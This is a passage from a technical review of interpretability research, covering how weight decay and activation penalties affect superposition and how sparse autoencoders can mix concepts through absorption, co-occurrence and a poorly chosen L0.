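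$$\tfrac{4}{3}\, p \,(2 - w^2) > \lambda,$$

which some row length can satisfy only if *p* is greater than 3λ/8. With λ = 0.01, the network would drop every feature that occurs in fewer than about 0.4 per cent of inputs. If frequency is inversely proportional to a feature's rank and one feature is active on average, only the 35 most frequent features would survive.

Dropping features makes the reconstruction worse. Liu and colleagues found that the loss under weight decay closely matched the error from the missing features alone, which is 4/3 times the sum of their frequencies. With the frequencies of the last example, an ideal network that kept the 100 most frequent of 1,000 features would miss 31 per cent of all feature occurrences. Among networks of equal dimension, those with more superposition had lower loss. Liu and colleagues therefore propose encouraging superposition to make language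 models more efficient, whereas someone who wants tidy features would discourage it.

Ordinary training doesn't seem to reach the regime without overlap. Liu and colleagues examined the final layer, where each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, in four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They found strong superposition in all four families, so whatever weight decay the developers used did not remove it.

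The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* studies the smallest version of the effect, with two features and one dimension. It trains a network with an L2 penalty on its two weights, and maps which features the network stores as the penalty strength λ rises from 0 to 0.1. The network can store one feature, both with opposite signs, or neither. As λ increases, it stores both less often, and instead stores one or neither. The maps from trained networks were noisy and only roughly matched the theoretical ones.

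For two equally important features, each absent with probability *s*, the loss function in the post implies exact boundaries between these options if the weights can only be 0, 1 or −1. Storing both is best while the weight decay strength λ is below *s*(1 − *s*)/6, storing one is best from there up to (1 − *s*)/6, and storing neither is best above that. If each feature is absent half the time, the boundaries are 0.042 and 0.083. If each is absent 90 per cent of the time, they are 0.015 and 0.017, so when features are rare, storing one is best only in a narrow range, and a slightly stronger penalty takes the network from storing both to storing neither.

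An L1 penalty on activations can discard features too. According to Elhage and colleagues, adding λ times the sum of the absolute hidden activations to the loss makes it easy to get rid of superposition in their toy models, "albeit at the cost of a higher loss". They give no figure for that cost. They interpret the penalty as removing features below a certain importance, especially those that don't lie along a single neuron axis. (Importance in these models is a factor that multiplies the error on a feature.)

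A short calculation shows the difference from weight decay. Suppose a feature with importance *I* has a neuron to itself, with the same weight *w* for encoding and decoding, and a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1 when it is present. Storing it lowers the total cost if

$$\frac{I}{3}\,(2w^2 - w^4) > \frac{\lambda}{2}\, w.$$

The feature's frequency does not appear in the inequality, because both the error and the activation penalty arise only when the feature is present. The best choice of *w* satisfies the inequality if *I* is greater than about 1.38λ. If the feature were spread evenly over two neurons, it would need an importance of about 1.95λ, which fits the remark about features that lie off the neuron axes. Weight decay therefore discards rare features, while an L1 penalty on activations discards features that contribute little to the loss when they occur, however common they are.

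The same calculation suggests a limit to what Elhage and colleagues claim. If two sufficiently important features with opposite signs share a neuron in a linear hidden layer, the pair survives, as in *Incidental polysemanticity*. An L1 penalty strong enough to remove all such pairs would also remove features the network could use.

Elhage and colleagues expect that removing superposition from real language models would greatly reduce their performance. Many features of language are extremely rare, such as facts about little-known people, and a network can pack many of them into each neuron. They estimate that a network with superposition performs about as well as a much larger one without it.

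These results are for networks with more features than dimensions. A network with neurons to spare does not need to drop features to make room for others, but a strong penalty could still make it drop some. Average overlap might then look better because the network has lost features. Any comparison of penalties should therefore report how many features each network still represents.

### Fewer directions in the path of training

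*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) appears to show weight decay increasing superposition in transformers. Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has memorised its training examples. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 300,000 parameters to add and multiply numbers modulo 97. A second set of networks also had to compute the sum of two squares. Each task had its own output layer, and the tasks shared all the other layers.

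To measure how compact the solutions were, Xu saved the weights throughout training and found the main directions in which they had moved. Adding the movement along the first *k* of these directions to the starting weights gives an approximation of the trained network. *k*\* is the smallest *k* for which this approximation is more than 90 per cent accurate on every task. The average values of *k*\* over three random seeds were as follows.

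| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*\* with two tasks | 8.3 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| *k*\* with three tasks | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Stronger weight decay tends to go with fewer directions, although neither row falls steadily and results vary a good deal between seeds. At a decay of 0.2, for example, the three networks trained on two tasks needed 6, 7 and 10 directions. Networks without weight decay never generalised, so they have no *k*\* to compare. Xu describes weight decay as a "compression pressure" that packs several algorithms more tightly into the same few directions.

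This does not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, because the two studies use "superposition" to mean different things. Xu applies the word to algorithms that share directions in the space of all the network's weights, and distinguishes this from features that share directions in a layer's activations. A network with a low *k*\* could have either monosemantic or polysemantic neurons. A low *k*\* also does not mean that the weights themselves are simple. When Xu kept only half of the possible directions in each weight matrix's change during training, accuracy fell to chance.

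The length of training may also have influenced the trend. The runs lasted 30,000 steps under the strongest decay and up to 250,000 under the weakest. Since *k*\* summarises the whole training path, a longer, more winding path could need more directions even if the final network were no less compact.

### Penalties on an autoencoder's weights

The experiments above apply penalties to the network under study. Jedryszek and Crook instead applied L1 and L2 penalties to the weights of sparse autoencoders, in addition to the usual sparsity constraint on the latents' activations. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different latents, and the penalties were meant to make the results more repeatable.

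The first tests used MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each autoencoder had 1,568 latents and an L1 penalty on their activations. Jedryszek and Crook counted a latent as shared if it matched a latent from another seed with a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder weights. They counted a latent as alive if the cosine between its own encoder and decoder weights was above 0.1. The results below are for their standard set-up, in which the encoder and decoder start with the same weights and every decoder direction has length 1.

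| | No weight penalty | L1 on weights | L2 on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared latents, as a share of live ones | 1.7% | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Shared latents, as a share of all | 1.7% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Latents with a close match in decoder direction | 48.3% | 51.6% | 42.9% |
| Average cosine with the best match | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

L2 does best only in the first row. When all latents are counted, L1 does slightly better than L2 on the strict criterion, and L2 does worse than no penalty on the two looser measures. The difference between the first two rows suggests that L2 left more than two fifths of the latents dead, producing a smaller set of live latents, a larger proportion of which were repeatable.

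The comparison between L1 and L2 has other weaknesses. The results are for one strength of each penalty, 0.001 for L1 and 0.00001 for L2, and the two penalties don't act on the same weights. The decoder directions are fixed at length 1, which makes their L2 penalty constant, so L2 affects only the encoder. L1 also affects the decoder, because the absolute values of a length-1 direction in 784 dimensions can add up to anything from 1, if the direction uses a single pixel, to 28, if it is spread evenly over all the pixels.

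Repeatability is also only indirect evidence about meaning, because two autoencoders could learn the same mixture of features. Jedryszek and Crook found that the shared latents looked more interpretable than random ones, typically resembling clean pen strokes, but this was a visual impression from examples.

They then trained autoencoders on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. This time they kept the codes sparse with TopK, which sets all but the *k* most active latents to zero on each input. The number of active latents is the same with and without the weight penalty, so any benefit can't come from a sparser code. An L2 penalty on the weights raised the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

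For *k* = 40, Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether the latents could steer the model. They added a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream while the model wrote text, then asked another language model whether this had changed how the text related to the latent's supposed concept.

| Pythia-70M, *k* = 40 | No weight penalty | L2 on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 16,384 | 1,699 |
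| Sampled latents with a valid explanation | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering attempts | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Mean absolute cosine between live decoder directions | 0.043 | 0.042 |

The success rate roughly doubled, but only among latents for which the automated method had produced a valid explanation. Of the 300 latents sampled from the L2 autoencoder, 115 had no valid explanation, and Jedryszek and Crook did not steer with them. Counting three failed attempts for each of these lowers the L2 rate to 72 out of 900, or 8.0 per cent. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as that between 6.3 and 8.0 per cent about one time in six. Some of the unexplained latents could have had clear effects, so the true rate might lie anywhere between 8.0 per cent and the rate among explained latents.

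The average interpretability score did not change, but it excludes latents without a valid explanation, so it does not reflect the larger number of latents that the method could not explain. Scores predicted steering success better under L2, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.06, although both correlations are weak.

### Is the gain only a smaller dictionary?

The L2 penalty left only about a tenth of the latents alive, so the improvement in steering and repeatability might come from having fewer latents. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents can include near-duplicates and latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. Removing these would raise the average quality of the latents without making any remaining one clearer.

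Jedryszek and Crook suspect this explains much of the benefit. At *k* = 40, the live decoder directions overlap almost exactly as much with L2 as without it, so they attribute the better steering to the removal of weak or redundant latents. They leave to future work the direct test of training an autoencoder with about 1,700 latents from the start and no weight penalty.

They also see signs that L2 may do more than set the dictionary's size. With *k* = 320, the mean absolute cosine of the live directions was 0.028 under L2, compared with 0.035 for both the unpenalised dictionary and random directions. But a smaller set of directions can spread further apart. In 512 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine of 16,384 directions can't be lower than 0.0435, barely below the random value of 0.0442, whereas the minimum for 1,699 directions is 0.037. So the dictionary's smaller size might explain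 even this reduction in overlap.

They also argue that the remaining latents are unlikely to be arbitrary, because independent runs converge on overlapping sets. They compare this with a method that repeatedly retrains an autoencoder, keeping only the latents that matter most for the model's predictions, and that ended with a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. Both approaches discard many latents, which suggests that large dictionaries contain considerable redundancy. These results don't show whether choosing the right number of latents in advance would work just as well.

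Pruning can also remove latents a user needs. If the samples are representative, steering once with each live latent in the unpenalised dictionary would succeed about 1,040 times, compared with about 140 times for the explained latents in the L2 dictionary. Many of those 1,040 successes may come from near-duplicates, but the study doesn't measure how many distinct concepts each dictionary covers. The effect of L2 also depends on the type of autoencoder. In BatchTopK, a variant that sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of inputs instead of for each one, the latents did not split into well-aligned and dead ones under L2.

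### The studies side by side

The table below lists these results alongside Ngugi's direct comparison. Only the first three rows concern layers with more neurons than features, and of those, only the first two are based on counting the features each neuron responds to.

| Study | Penalty and target | Regime | Measure | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jermyn and colleagues, recovering features | L1 on activations | 1,024 ReLU neurons, 512 features | Neurons with *r* above 0.999 | More monosemantic neurons; higher task loss if too strong |
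| Jermyn and colleagues, absolute values | L2 on biases only | 2,048 ReLU neurons, 512 features | Adapted *r* | Fewer monosemantic neurons when decay is fast |
| Ngugi | L1 against L2 on weights | 12 ReLU or GELU neurons per layer, 8 features | Overlap of an autoencoder's directions | 8.3% less interference with L2 in the one pair that isolates the penalty |
| Elhage and colleagues | L1 on activations | More features than dimensions | Presence of superposition; no figures | Less superposition, higher loss, unimportant features dropped |
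| Liu and colleagues | L2 on weights | 1,000 features, 10 to 100 dimensions, linear layer | Fraction of features stored | Less overlap, rare features dropped |
| *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* | L2 on weights | Two features, one dimension, linear layer | Which features the network stores | One feature stored, or none |
| Xu | L2 on weights | Transformers; number of features unknown | Directions needed to rebuild the trained weights | Fewer directions, with an uneven trend; neurons not examined |
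| Jedryszek and Crook, MNIST | L1 or L2 on autoencoder weights | 1,568 latents, 784 dimensions | Agreement between seeds | More agreement with both; L2 ahead only among live latents |
| Jedryszek and Crook, Pythia-70M | L2 on autoencoder weights | 16,384 latents, 512 dimensions | Agreement, steering, interpretability scores | More agreement, better steering among explained latents, unchanged scores, about 90% of latents dead |

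## Why the sparsest code can mix concepts

Researchers who use sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability expect the sparsest accurate code to have one latent per concept. This is provable for some data, but for other data the sparsest code mixes concepts, and an autoencoder that minimises its loss better will mix them more. The proofs and counterexamples concern limits or penalties on the activations of latents, not on weights. The latents are sensible axes to inspect because sparsity singles them out. The examples measure mixing by comparing each latent's direction with known concepts.

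### When sparse coding recovers the features

Sparsity lets us read many features from few dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. Methods that search for a sparse code can work with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. But these methods start from known feature directions, which an autoencoder also has to find.

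In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove that sparse data can determine both the directions and the code. Each input is a sum of feature directions, with at most *k* of the *m* features active. One version of their theorem has these conditions:

- No two different codes with at most *k* active features produce the same input. This requires any 2*k* of the directions to be linearly independent.
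- Every possible set of *k* features occurs together in *k* + 1 inputs, with strengths drawn independently and at random.
- The learned dictionary has *m* directions and reconstructs every input exactly, with at most *k* active latents.

The learned directions then match the true ones, apart from order and scale, with probability 1. For example, when *k* = 1, each input is a multiple of one true direction, and the dictionary must reproduce it with one learned direction. Two features can't share a learned direction, because their true directions would then be parallel, which the first condition rules out. Since there are *m* features and *m* learned directions, each feature must have its own.

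For ten features, two of them active at a time, the theorem requires three inputs for each of the 45 pairs, or 135. The inputs can have as few as four dimensions. With 512 features and eight active at a time, the requirement rises to about 10¹⁸ inputs, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may well succeed with far fewer. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the code, or that a small reconstruction error means the directions are nearly right.

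Real concepts break the second condition most obviously. The theorem requires every combination of features to occur, even if some are rare, but it doesn't require the features to be statistically independent. Because the theorem limits the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations, it doesn't guarantee that an L1 penalty prefers the true code.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies autoencoders more directly. It assumes independent features stored in superposition and an autoencoder that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, with no L1 penalty. If no two feature directions have a positive dot product and the autoencoder has one latent per feature, then as the features become extremely rare, the optimal solution is unique and recovers every feature. In that limit, almost every non-empty input contains a single feature,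 so this is again the easy case of *k* = 1.

When features are less rare, a wrong code can still reconstruct the input exactly. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second axis, so they partly cancel to leave 0.2. The autoencoder's code gives the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This reconstructs the input perfectly, but it omits the third feature and makes the second, which is the strongest, appear weaker than the first. No autoencoder could do better from this input alone, because the activations would be the same if the second feature had a strength of 0.2 and the third were absent. Opposite pairs violate Hillar and Sommer's first condition.

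Cui and colleagues also claim that for features arranged in a regular polygon, an autoencoder with latents along the true directions is optimal even when the features aren't rare. This can't be right in general. For example, three features could be arranged in a triangle in the plane, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Latents along the true directions return strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0, so they reconstruct the input imperfectly. The theorem allows extra latents, and four latents along the positive and negative directions of the two axes would reconstruct every input exactly, though three of them match no feature. This counterexample supports the paper's broader point more strongly than the theorem does, because improving the reconstruction makes the latents correspond less well to the features.

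As a remedy, they propose to weight the reconstruction error differently in each input dimension:

$$\bigl\lVert \Gamma(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) \bigr\rVert_2^2,$$

where Γ is a diagonal matrix with smaller weights for more polysemantic dimensions. This reduces the pressure to reproduce dimensions in which many features interfere. Cui and colleagues report that it made latents significantly more monosemantic and interpretable in their experiments. It can't recover strengths that have already cancelled, and one needs an estimate of how polysemantic each dimension is. Their theory also assumes independent features, so it doesn't cover concepts that imply one another.

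### When one concept implies another

Every elephant is an animal, so the combination "elephant but not animal" never occurs. The requirement that every combination occur therefore fails, and the true dictionary is no longer the only one that fits. Replacing the elephant latent's direction with the sum of the "elephant" and "animal" directions gives a second dictionary, in which each input needs no more latents than before. The sparsity penalty then determines which dictionary is learned, and L1 favours the mixed one.

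Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the direction for "animal" and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the direction for "elephant", perpendicular and of length 1. The network's activation is $\mathbf{f}_1$ for other animals, $\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$ for elephants, and zero otherwise. A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the animal direction the elephant latent has taken over. The two latents read the activation **x** as

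$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\bigl((\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta \mathbf{f}_2) \cdot \mathbf{x}\bigr), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{f}_2 \cdot \mathbf{x}),$$

and the decoder returns $z_1 \mathbf{f}_1 + z_2(\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta \mathbf{f}_1)$.

For an animal that isn't an elephant, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the decoder returns $\mathbf{f}_1$. For an elephant, $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the decoder returns

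$$(1 - \delta)\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2 + \delta \mathbf{f}_1 = \mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2.$$

Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the sum of the activations on an elephant falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. At δ = 1 the first latent no longer fires for elephants, an effect called absorption. It now means "animal, except elephants", and the second latent means "elephant, and therefore animal".

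Part of that saving comes from making the second decoder direction longer, which autoencoders with fixed-length directions don't allow. A short calculation shows that absorption still pays without it. If the second direction has length 1, its latent must have an activation of $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, and the L1 cost of an elephant is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. The sum of squares behaves differently. It equals $2 - 2\delta + 2\delta^2$, which is lowest at δ = 0.5.

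| Cost of an elephant, unit-length directions (illustrative) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents (L0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 2.00 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Sum of squared activations (L2) | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| P(C) of the two decoder directions | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

An L2 penalty on the latents would therefore weaken absorption without removing it. The animal latent would still fire for elephants, at half strength, so someone using it as an animal detector would miss fewer animals. But if there were spare latents, L2 would also spread each concept over many duplicate latents, just as it spreads weight over neurons.

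Since exact reconstruction is possible at every δ, even a very weak L1 penalty favours complete absorption in this example. This is true however rarely elephants occur, although their frequency affects how strongly training pushes towards absorption. A hard limit on the number of active latents rewards only complete absorption, because partial absorption still uses two latents. Any method that rewards sparse codes is therefore at risk of absorption, whether or not it has an L1 term.

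Concepts are somewhat harder to absorb when their strengths vary. If "animal" has strength *a* and "elephant" has strength *b*, the animal latent needs an activation of *a* − δ*b*. When this is negative, the ReLU returns zero and the decoder adds too much "animal", which causes an error. Absorption avoids this error only if the general concept is always at least δ times as strong as the specific one.

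The general latent looks reliable until someone tests the exceptions. In an autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma language models, a latent that seems to stand for words beginning with S does not fire on "short". A latent for deception could likewise fail to fire on a kind of deception that has its own latent. Such a gap is hard to find by reading the inputs on which the latent fires, because those inputs all look right.

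Matryoshka autoencoders are the best-known remedy. They arrange the latents in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the whole input by itself. General concepts tend to end up in the smallest group because they reduce the error on many inputs. If the elephant latent is outside that group, it can't compensate for an inactive animal latent in the group's reconstruction.

The effect is easy to calculate if the smallest group contains only the animal latent. On an elephant, that latent alone leaves a squared error of 1 + δ², so absorption now has a price of δ². With an L1 strength of 0.1 and both reconstruction errors given equal weight, the best δ is about 0.05, where the ordinary autoencoder would go to 1. (This ignores the shrinkage that L1 also causes.)

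The nested requirement can introduce a different kind of mixing. The animal latent must now reconstruct elephants as well as possible without other latents, which pulls its direction toward "elephant". If only its own reconstruction mattered, the best direction would tilt by about 6 degrees when one animal in ten is an elephant, and by about 32 degrees when half of them are. Training also penalises the full dictionary's error, which limits the tilt because a tilted latent would add a little "elephant" to every other animal. So Matryoshka training can keep the general latent from missing its exceptions, but it may blend common exceptions into that latent.

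### Concepts that often occur together

Neither concept has to imply the other for a sparse code to merge them. Mencattini and colleagues explain this with an extension of rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that asks how short a message can be for a given accuracy. They define the rate *R* as the average number of active latents and the distortion *D* as the average squared reconstruction error. To these they add polysemanticity, *P*, measured with the score P(C). The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is the lowest rate that any autoencoder in a chosen class can reach within limits on the other two:

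$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf \{ R(\theta) : D(\theta) \le D_0,\; P(\theta) \le P_0 \},$$

where θ stands for the autoencoder's parameters.

Their first theorem is that this function never increases as the limit $P_0$ is relaxed, so demanding less polysemanticity can't lower the rate at a given distortion, or the distortion at a given rate. The proof is that a stricter limit allows only a subset of the autoencoders a looser limit allows, and the best autoencoder in the subset can't beat the best in the full set.

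The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, but it is weaker than it sounds. Mencattini and colleagues write that tightening monosemanticity is "never a free lunch", yet the theorem allows for no loss of accuracy, as they acknowledge elsewhere. The same proof would work for any property in place of polysemanticity, including one with no connection to meaning. It also compares only the best possible autoencoders, so a real one that falls short of the best could become both more monosemantic and more accurate.

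To find out when the price is positive, they assume that the concept directions are perpendicular and that each concept is either absent or present at strength 1. The autoencoder has no biases, and each latent writes a sum of whole concepts. A monosemantic autoencoder that never reports an absent concept, and has no duplicate latents, then obeys

$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_0,$$

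where the right-hand side is the average number of concepts present. Each concept that is present adds 1 to the total. If its latent fires, the 1 is part of the rate, and if it doesn't, the 1 is part of the squared error. A monosemantic code can move costs between the two but can't reduce their sum. A latent that writes two concepts at once can, because it removes two units of error for one unit of rate.

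In an illustrative case, two concepts occur together in 30 per cent of inputs, and each occurs alone in another 10 per cent. At most one latent may fire per input. An input contains 0.8 concepts on average.

| Code | Rate | Error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per concept, at most one active | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The same, plus a latent for both together | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One latent per concept, both allowed to fire | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

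The second code is the best by the usual criteria of sparsity and reconstruction. It is also the only one with a polysemantic latent, which lies halfway between the two concepts and raises P(C) from 0 to 0.17. A monosemantic code needs a rate of 0.8, or 60 per cent more active latents, to match the second code's accuracy. Mencattini and colleagues call this increase a rate tax and prove a general lower bound on it.

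The example depends partly on the strengths being fixed. If they varied independently between 0 and 1, the combined latent could no longer reproduce both concepts exactly, but it would still cut the average error from 0.05 to 0.025 or less. Combining the concepts therefore still helps when the code has reached its limit on active latents.

In that example the dictionary had room for an extra latent, so any joint occurrence made the combined latent useful. A narrow dictionary must give something up. Mencattini and colleagues work through the case of three concepts, two latents and at most two active at once. Suppose the latents stand for concepts 2 and 3, and concept 1 has none. One alternative replaces the latent for concept 2 with a latent that fires when 1 and 2 are both present, and writes both. It saves one unit of error whenever concepts 1 and 2 occur together, and adds one whenever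 2 occurs without 1. The replacement therefore reduces the error if

$$\Pr(1 \text{ and } 2) > \Pr(2 \text{ without } 1),$$

that is, if concept 1 is present in more than half of the inputs that contain concept 2.

Mencattini and colleagues base their claim that mixing doesn't require correlation on such inequalities. The claim is correct for common concepts, such as two independent ones that are each present in 60 per cent of inputs. But if concept 1 is present in fewer than half of all inputs, it can be present in at least half of the inputs with concept 2 only if the two are positively correlated. Sparse features are present in far fewer than half of inputs, so this particular replacement requires them to be correlated, even though correlation doesn't appear in the formula.

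The theory fits their experiments with synthetic data, at least qualitatively. They trained autoencoders on 20 concepts in six dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts active per input, and varied both the number of active latents and the strength of a penalty on polysemanticity. Lowering P(C) required more active latents or a larger error. However, the theory assumes that the concepts' directions are perpendicular, which is impossible for 20 directions in six dimensions. Also, if the concepts were independent, only about 12 per cent of inputs would contain two or more. Some of the mixing could therefore come from overlapping directions rather than from concepts occurring together.

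Mencattini and colleagues conclude from their toy model that changing the architecture or the optimiser can't reduce polysemanticity at the same rate and distortion, and that only changing the training data could. This holds for an autoencoder that is already optimal and whose optimum mixes concepts. A user might also accept a less sparse code. In the two-concept example, 0.3 more active latents per input would give each concept its own latent with no loss of accuracy, which may be worthwhile for someone who wants to understand a model.

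### Variables that are active on every input

So far we have assumed that the true concepts are sparse, but a network may compute with variables that aren't. For example, a model might draw whichever animal the user names. Its first layers translate the name into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw the animal from those numbers. All 50 matter for every drawing. Someone who set them by hand to describe a unicorn would get a drawing of one, even if the word had never appeared in the model's training data.

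A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might nevertheless find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and perhaps "fat giraffe" with a larger dictionary. Each input would then need one latent instead of 50. These latents would be easy to describe in words, but the later layers would have no variable for "giraffe". The autoencoder would have found groups in the data instead of the variables the model uses to process the inputs.

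The type of penalty also affects which code is favoured. In a simple example, the 50 attributes have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each has strength 1 on a given animal. The attribute code then has an L1 penalty of 50. A single latent for the animal, also with a direction of length 1, has an activation and L1 penalty of √50, or about 7.1, so L1 strongly favours it. The sum of squares is 50 for both codes, so an L2 penalty favours neither.

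The argument applies beyond this one model. Variables that summarise a complicated world well tend to vary freely, so that a few of them can describe many situations. Temperature and volume do this for a gas, and neither is usually zero. A method that looks for rarely active variables will tend to miss such variables. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) makes the related point that each type of sparse autoencoder assumes a certain structure in how a network encodes concepts, so changing the type can reveal some concepts and hide others.

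One reply is that a language model handles many tasks besides drawing animals. It may track the mood of a verb in a Latin sentence and the current position in a block of computer code, but it rarely needs both at once. Variables that are dense within one task can therefore be sparse over the whole dataset. Limited dictionary size also favours the attributes, because 50 attribute latents leave more room for other tasks than 1,000 animal latents do. Which code the autoencoder learns depends on the width of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, so a wider autoencoder isn't always a better guide to the model's own variables.

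Sparsity doesn't always favour combined concepts, and the sparser code can depend on whether we measure by L0 or L1. Suppose inputs combine nine colours with nine shapes. If each input has one colour and one shape, a single latent for "red triangle" replaces two separate ones. If each input contains three colours and three shapes, and a combined latent fires whenever both its parts are present, nine combined latents fire where six separate ones would do. The separate code is then sparser by L0, but the combined code is still sparser by L1, with a total activation of 4.2 against 6, because its nine latents can each fire weakly.

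A combined latent may also represent a single concept. "Einstein" can be broken down into concepts such as "physicist" and "German-born", but few people would call a latent for Einstein polysemantic. P(C) can't settle such cases because its value depends on the experimenter's list of concepts. A latent for "red triangle" contributes 0.5 to the average if the list contains only "red" and "triangle", and 0 if the list also includes "red triangle".

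Whether the combination is a concept for the model depends on what later parts of the network use. Some might use the elephant direction to retrieve facts about elephants, while others use "size" or "furriness" from the same activations. Both descriptions would then be correct. Sceptics answer that if "elephant" is only a combination of attributes, it is not a separate concept. They argue that a model with a separate elephant concept could represent a tiny, pink, trunkless elephant and still distinguish it from a tiny, pink, trunkless rabbit, which requires an "elephant" direction apart from all the attribute directions.

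If a model uses both animals and attributes as variables, no standard sparse autoencoder can represent them all faithfully. When 1,000 animals and 50 attributes share the same 50 dimensions, either the animal latents or the attribute latents can reproduce the activation on their own. Using both sets at full strength would give twice the activation. Halving every latent corrects the reconstruction, but then no latent has the value that the later layers use.

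## Does sparsity track interpretability in language-model autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because their latents seemed easier to understand than neurons. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues found that latents scored higher for interpretability than the neurons of the small language models they studied. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Predictions based on automated descriptions of a BatchTopK autoencoder's latents were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers froze the encoder's weights at random values and kept the code equally sparse, only about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 70 per cent.

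Training therefore finds latents that are easier to describe than random ones of the same sparsity. But it doesn't follow that a sparser code is always more interpretable, that a latent has to fire rarely to be meaningful, or that a high score proves a latent has a single meaning.

The autoencoders in this section all restrict the activations of their latents, either with a sparsity penalty such as L1 or with a cap on the number of active latents. None of the experiments penalises the weights of the language model. The restriction singles out the latents as the axes to interpret. The studies measure interpretability in different ways, which explains much of their disagreement.

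### Too sparse and not sparse enough

Researchers usually choose L0, the average number of latents active per input, as a compromise, because lowering it makes the code sparser but increases reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that latents mix features when it is set too high or too low.

Their smallest test has five features with perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present in 40 per cent of inputs, so two are active on average. One feature, A, tends to occur with each of the other four, and there are no other correlations. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Another, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution and moved away from it. Its latents for the other four features each took on some of A's direction, but none of one another's. When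 A instead tended to be absent when the others were present, their latents took on a negative component of A's direction.

Suppose, for example, that the autoencoder has no latent available for A on some input, and the constant term in its decoder already supplies 0.4 of A. If A is present in 60 per cent of the inputs on which B's latent fires, the squared error along A is smallest when that latent adds another 0.2, which reduces the error from 0.28 to 0.24. If A is present in only 20 per cent of those inputs, the error is smallest when B's latent subtracts 0.2. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter" in this way.

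A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. The autoencoder learned the true features at an L0 of 11, but mixed them at 5 and at 18. The mixing was worse at 5, where it affected every latent, than at 18, where many latents were still correct. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder also reconstructed the inputs better than one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88, so ranking the two by sparsity and reconstruction would favour the one with mixed features.

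For a real language model, the true L0 is unknown, so they propose a way to estimate it. They project each of *b* inputs onto each of the *h* decoder directions, sort all *bh* projections from largest to smallest, and read off the value at position *nb*:

$$s_n = z_{(nb)}, \qquad z_{ti} = (\mathbf{x}_t - \mathbf{b}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i,$$

where **b** is the decoder's constant term. In the larger toy model, 500 inputs and 50 latents give 25,000 projections. If the latents match the features, about 5,500 of the projections belong to features that are present, and the rest are zero. With *n* = 12, the score is the 6,000th largest value, which should therefore be close to zero. Latents that mix features also project onto inputs that lack their main feature, which raises the score. In the toy model the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11, for *n* = 12 and for *n* = 18.

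The mean cosine between decoder directions also identified the right L0, which gives some support to Ngugi's kind of measure. But the true features in this test are perpendicular, so a correct dictionary should have low overlap, and the autoencoders compared differ only in L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. In both, the projection score rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. They also ran a sparse probing benchmark with more than 100 tasks. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on only the few latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without some property. Performance peaked at about the same L0. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which is too low on this evidence.

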